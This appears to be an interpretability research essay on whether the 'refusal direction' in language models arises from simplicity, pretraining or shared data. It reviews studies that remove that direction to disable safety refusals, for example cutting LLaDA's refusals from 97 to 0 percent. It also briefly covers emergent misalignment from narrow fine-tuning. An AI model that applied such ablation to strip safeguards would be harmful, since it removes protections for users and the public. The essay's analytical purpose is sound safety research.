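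Comparing such models requires a map between their activations, and the choice of text used to fit the map matters. Suppose a linear map M carries model A's average harmful activation to model B's, and does the same for the harmless averages. Then

M r(A) = M μ(harmful, A) − M μ(harmless, A) = r(B)

The map carries one refusal direction onto the other whether or not they represent the same thing. A fair test requires fitting the map on text unrelated to harm or refusal.

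### The case for simplicity

The best evidence for convergence in form is that Arditi and colleagues found a controlling direction in all 13 models they studied, which came from four developers. Six of the models had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning and seven through preference optimization. If the direction depended on the details of one company's training, it should have been missing from some of these model families.

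*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) extended the result to masked diffusion models, which generate text differently. They start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in the blanks over many steps. Each position can draw on every other position, including later ones.

Removing one direction from LLaDA 8B Instruct, a model of this type, cut its refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 97 percent to zero. The share of its answers that Llama Guard 2 labeled safe fell from 99 to 16 percent. The closely related LLaDA 1.5 gave similar results. A third model, MMaDA, was a weak test because it refused only 26 percent of the requests to begin with.

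A more general argument, about the form of solutions, supports the idea that simple solutions are also shared across models. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) found that deeper networks tend toward solutions whose internal representations have lower effective rank.

The argument about content comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung and colleagues. They propose that neural networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared representation of the world. To measure this, they check whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar to each other, which avoids the problem of coordinates. They give three reasons to expect convergence:

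- A network that has to perform many tasks has fewer representations to choose from.
- Larger networks are better able to find the best representation.
- Networks are biased toward simple solutions, and more strongly so as they grow.

If this is right, simplicity could help produce convergence in content. But the argument depends on large models learning many tasks from a lot of data, which describes pretraining much better than a short fine-tune on refusals. It therefore gives a reason to expect different base models to represent harm in similar ways, and safety fine-tuning could then use those representations. The measured agreement between language and vision models also reached only about 0.16 on a scale whose maximum is 1.

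### Pretraining as the source

The pretraining account holds that a base model already has the refusal direction, or most of what is needed to form one, and that safety training connects it to the model's behavior. Unlike simplicity alone, this account predicts that fine-tunes of the same base model should share a direction regardless of which refusals they were trained on, and that the direction should differ between models where their base models differ.

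Arditi and colleagues tested this account in an appendix to their paper. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through four chat models and their corresponding base models, then measured the cosine similarity between every activation at the last token and the chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that safety fine-tuning repurposes a representation that already exists.

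The test did not intervene on the base models, so it shows that the direction separates the two kinds of prompt but not that it controls anything. Separating them is also fairly easy. Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations in a base model are 10 units apart, and the chat model's refusal direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.3 with the line between them. The averages are still 3 units apart along the refusal direction. If individual prompts vary by about half a unit, this direction separates them almost perfectly, even though it is mostly unrelated to the base model's difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

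In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct model, and a separate fine-tune of the base model on Tulu, an open instruction dataset. They then intervened on the models, using directions from one version in another. The table shows refusal rates on 100 harmful requests with the direction removed and on 100 harmless requests with it added.

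| Model tested | Source of direction | Harmful, direction removed | Harmless, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | Tulu | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |
| Tulu | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| Tulu | Tulu | 79% | 100% |
| Tulu | Base | 99% | 85% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. This is evidence against the simplest version of the pretraining account, in which fine-tuning reuses the base model's difference between harmful and harmless prompts unchanged.

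In the same paper, Du and colleagues also computed a truthfulness direction, the difference in activations between true and false statements. The base model's truthfulness direction could flip the Instruct model's true-or-false answers about as well as the Instruct model's own direction. Their method can therefore detect a direction that survives from pretraining, but it mostly did not find one for refusal in Llama.

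Du and colleagues measured the three Llama directions at the same layer but at different token positions, and they used different templates for the base and chat prompts. Both differences complicate the comparison, and Nakamura's measurements showed how much mismatched templates can distort such comparisons. The Gemma 2 9B results are easier to interpret because both directions came from the same layer and the last token. In that model, removing the chat model's own direction ended all refusals, while removing the base model's direction left 87 percent.

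The other complication is Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Removing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85 to 13 percent, nearly as much as removing the chat model's own direction, which cut them to 4 percent. Adding the base model's direction led to refusals on 27 percent of harmless requests, compared with 68 percent for the chat model's. So pretraining may supply more of the direction in some models than in others.

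Transfer from a chat model to its base model seems to work better than the reverse. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, which found that base models refuse some harmful requests and that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model. This asymmetry makes sense if activity along that direction can already make the base model refuse, but harmful requests do not yet produce much of it. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect recognizing harm to refusing, and the base model's difference-in-means direction would capture only the recognition.

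### Refusal circuits in base models

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a base model that produce its occasional refusals. They searched Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B for a refusal circuit, a small set of MLP neurons that can produce refusals without the other MLP neurons. Each circuit they found contained less than 1 percent of the model's parameters.

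On harmful prompts from BeaverTails, the three intact base models refused 48, 35 and 16 percent of the time. All three refused every prompt when only the circuit's neurons were active in the MLP layers, and no prompts when the circuit was removed. On HarmBench, removing the circuit raised the rate of harmful answers from 33–48 percent to 88–91 percent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

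These results show that safety fine-tuning doesn't have to build refusal from nothing, but they are weaker evidence that the base model has a distinct refusal mechanism. Yu and colleagues chose the neurons by optimization, so that the circuit would produce refusals and the remaining neurons would produce harmful answers. Choosing which neurons to keep is a form of training, and it can produce a behavior the intact model doesn't have. The jump from 16 to 100 percent in Mistral suggests that some of this happened. Random sets of neurons are a lenient control because they weren't optimized. A stricter control would use the same search to find a circuit for an arbitrary behavior, such as answering every request with a recipe.

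Yu and colleagues also found that the circuits weren't unique. Separate searches of the same model produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.26, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 neurons each would share about 41, which is far more than chance but less than half of each circuit. The circuits could still all write along the same direction, since many neurons can contribute to one direction. Yu and colleagues did not count directions, so their results support the pretraining account of where refusal comes from but don't explain why a single direction controls it.

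It is also unclear where the base models learned to refuse. Recent pretraining data may well include conversations in which earlier chatbots refuse requests. If so, the base models would have learned from the same kind of text that developers use for safety training, and the pretraining account would overlap with an account based on shared data.

### Shared data as the source

Models from different companies may be less independent than they appear, because their developers may use the same public datasets, train on answers written by another company's model, or have settled on the same polite phrases. If the direction comes from this shared material, two different base models trained on the same refusals should converge in content, while copies of one base model trained on very different refusals should diverge. Varied data could also weaken convergence in form, as Labunets found when varied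 openings reduced one direction's control over refusal.

The refusals are almost certainly alike. Shnaidman and colleagues detected refusals in LLaDA with a list of just 12 stock phrases, and Arditi and colleagues had done the same with similar phrases in all 13 models they studied.

Shared sources are common in research too. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on the same safety prompts from BeaverTails and everyday instructions from Alpaca. The written reasoning in their data came from GPT-4o. Gemma 2 9B had also learned from a larger teacher model during its original training.

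The diffusion results make one version of this account less likely. Labunets' derivation concerns the first token of the answer, which an ordinary chat model predicts from the last position of the prompt. LLaDA doesn't have to write from left to right, and it predicts each missing token at that token's own position. It still has a controlling direction, and directions measured at template tokens before the user's request worked about as well as those measured after it. Repeated phrases might still push activations the same way in such a model, but not by the exact mechanism Labunets describes.

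Shnaidman and colleagues also tested whether LLaDA's direction depends on language. A direction computed from English prompts stopped refusals of Chinese requests, and vice versa. In both cases, at most 3 percent of answers still contained a refusal phrase. The direction therefore seems to represent something more general than the wording of English refusals. This convergence in content is between two languages inside one model, where the coordinates are the same, so it is easier to achieve than convergence between two models.

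Some of the agreement also comes from researchers using similar methods. Arditi et al., Shnaidman et al. and Du et al. all took harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, and Nguyen et al. reused Arditi et al.'s prompts. If the two datasets differ in something besides harm, such as tone or length, that difference would affect every refusal direction in the same way.

### Do refusal directions transfer between families?

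Shnaidman and colleagues took the refusal direction from LLaDA and removed it from Llama 3 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The removal had no measurable effect on refusals or the safety of the answers, and they concluded that the direction is specific to diffusion models. This conclusion goes too far, because they did not fit a map between the two models. A vector copied from one network to a separately trained one is close to a random direction in the second, and removing a random direction normally does very little. The removal would probably have had no measurable effect even if both models represented refusal in the same way.

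Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, reports what seems to be the only successful mapping of a refusal direction between model families. Cristofano described one model's refusal direction as a mixture of 20 concepts and used the same mixture to identify a direction in another model. Six of the eight model pairs tested combined different families, and in those six, removing the mapped direction cut refusal rates from 92–99 percent to 1–14 percent.

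The controls make a chance result unlikely. In one pair of models, the mapped direction lowered refusals by 81 percentage points, a random direction lowered them by 2.1 points, and a direction for mathematics had no useful effect. Cristofano interprets the results as evidence that refusal has the same meaning in every model tested.

The choice of concepts undermines this interpretation. The 20 include the differences between harmful and harmless requests, between compliant answers and refusals, and between stock refusals and blunt demands. Cristofano computed each of these in both models. The first is almost the definition of a refusal direction, so the second model's own refusal direction was nearly available before any mapping. Fitting a map on harmful and harmless prompts has the same problem.

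One fix would be to drop every concept related to harm, safety or refusal and see whether the mapping still works. It would also help to compare the mapped direction with the second model's own harmful-minus-harmless concept, which uses no information from the first model. If the two worked equally well, the mapping would have contributed nothing.

The paper also reports using 300 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, which contains only 100. It states that only harmless prompts were run on the second model to find the direction, which contradicts its own description of the concepts. Convergence in content between model families therefore remains largely untested, though there is good evidence for convergence in form.

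### Fine-tunes of the same base model

Some striking cases of convergence involve models that share a starting point. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in Qwen2.5 14B Instruct with only nine rank-one LoRA updates.

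"Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment" reports that removing a misalignment direction computed from one fine-tuned model greatly reduced bad behavior in others, even those trained on different datasets and with higher-rank LoRA. The direction was therefore much the same across these datasets and ranks. This supports the idea that training finds one simple solution, but only for a single starting model, because all of the models were fine-tuned from the same Qwen model.

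In the example with danger and illegality, every fine-tune of model A learns the direction (3, 1), because those are the strengths its base model gives to the two features. This result fits the simplicity explanation, since every run found the same one-dimensional solution, and also the pretraining explanation, since the base model determined which solution it was. Further fine-tunes of model A would not distinguish between the two explanations. Only fine-tuning from a different starting point, such as model B, shows what stays the same when the base model changes.

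Models fine-tuned from the same base can end up with related but different refusal directions. In Du and colleagues' experiment, removing the Instruct model's own direction cut its refusals from 98 to 1 percent, while removing the Tulu model's direction from it cut them to 36 percent.

The Tulu model is also an exception to convergence in form. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, but removing that direction left it refusing 79 percent of harmful ones. Removing the same direction reduced refusal more in the Instruct model than in the Tulu model. The Tulu model may have ways to refuse that the Instruct model lacks, or, as Du and colleagues suggest, preference training may have reduced the Instruct model's general tendency to refuse. Either way, the fine-tuning data or method seems to affect how much of refusal one direction controls, even when the base model stays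 the same.

The directions in Nguyen and colleagues' models also varied between training methods. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions from the three methods became more similar in layers 13 to 21 and then diverged. In Qwen3 8B, only the plain-answer and preference-trained models showed this pattern, and it was weakest in Llama 3.1 8B. Sampling error explains little of the divergence. When Nguyen and colleagues recomputed each direction from resampled prompts, its similarity to the original stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models.

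The component with the largest effect on refusal also differed between training methods. In Llama, it was an attention head after training on plain answers and an MLP layer after training on written reasoning. If pretraining fully determined the mechanism, changing the training method should have made less difference. Simplicity doesn't predict these differences either, because it gives no reason for the two methods to produce different directions.

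### An experiment that could decide

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the base model and the refusal data independently. They could take four base models from different developers and fine-tune each on four refusal datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. This gives 48 models. The training method and the harmless data would be the same throughout, while the refusal datasets would differ in topic, wording, language and who or what wrote the answers. The three explanations make different predictions:

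| Comparison | Simplicity | Pretraining | Shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model, different refusals | One direction each; content may differ | Same content | Content follows the refusals |
| Different base models, same refusals | One direction each; content may differ | Content follows the base model | Same content |
| Different base models, different refusals | One direction each; content may differ | Content follows the base model | Different content, and possibly more directions |

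Testing for convergence in form would require running the removal and addition tests on new prompts, then searching for other directions that can control refusal independently. A model that keeps refusing after the direction is removed, as the Tulu fine-tune does, would be evidence against convergence.

To test for convergence in content, the researchers could fit a map between each pair of models on ordinary text that contains no harmful requests or refusals. They would then use it to carry one model's direction into the other and repeat both tests there. Pairs of models that differ only in their random seed would show the best result to expect, and random directions would show the worst.

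The researchers could also compare the directions without maps, by running the same borderline prompts through every model and recording how far each activation lies along that model's own refusal direction. If two directions represent the same thing, they should rank the prompts in a similar order. Requests that are dangerous but legal, or illegal but harmless, would be among the most useful prompts because they help distinguish between possible meanings of the directions.

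Nguyen and colleagues came closest to this design, but they varied the training method instead of the refusal data and compared directions only among models with the same starting point. They also describe Qwen3 8B as a reasoning model, which suggests it had already had some post-training. But they have released their models, so other researchers could fit maps between the three families without training anything new. The full experiment wouldn't be very expensive either, since Nguyen and colleagues did all their training on a single GPU.

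Choosing the base models would be the hardest part. Companies pretrain on overlapping web text, so two base models could give the same result because they learned from the same pages. At least one of the four should be pretrained on a corpus that excludes chatbot conversations, and ideally another on a corpus with much less text about harmful subjects. If a model with so little exposure to either kind of text still acquired a single refusal direction after fine-tuning, pretraining could hardly explain the convergence in form.
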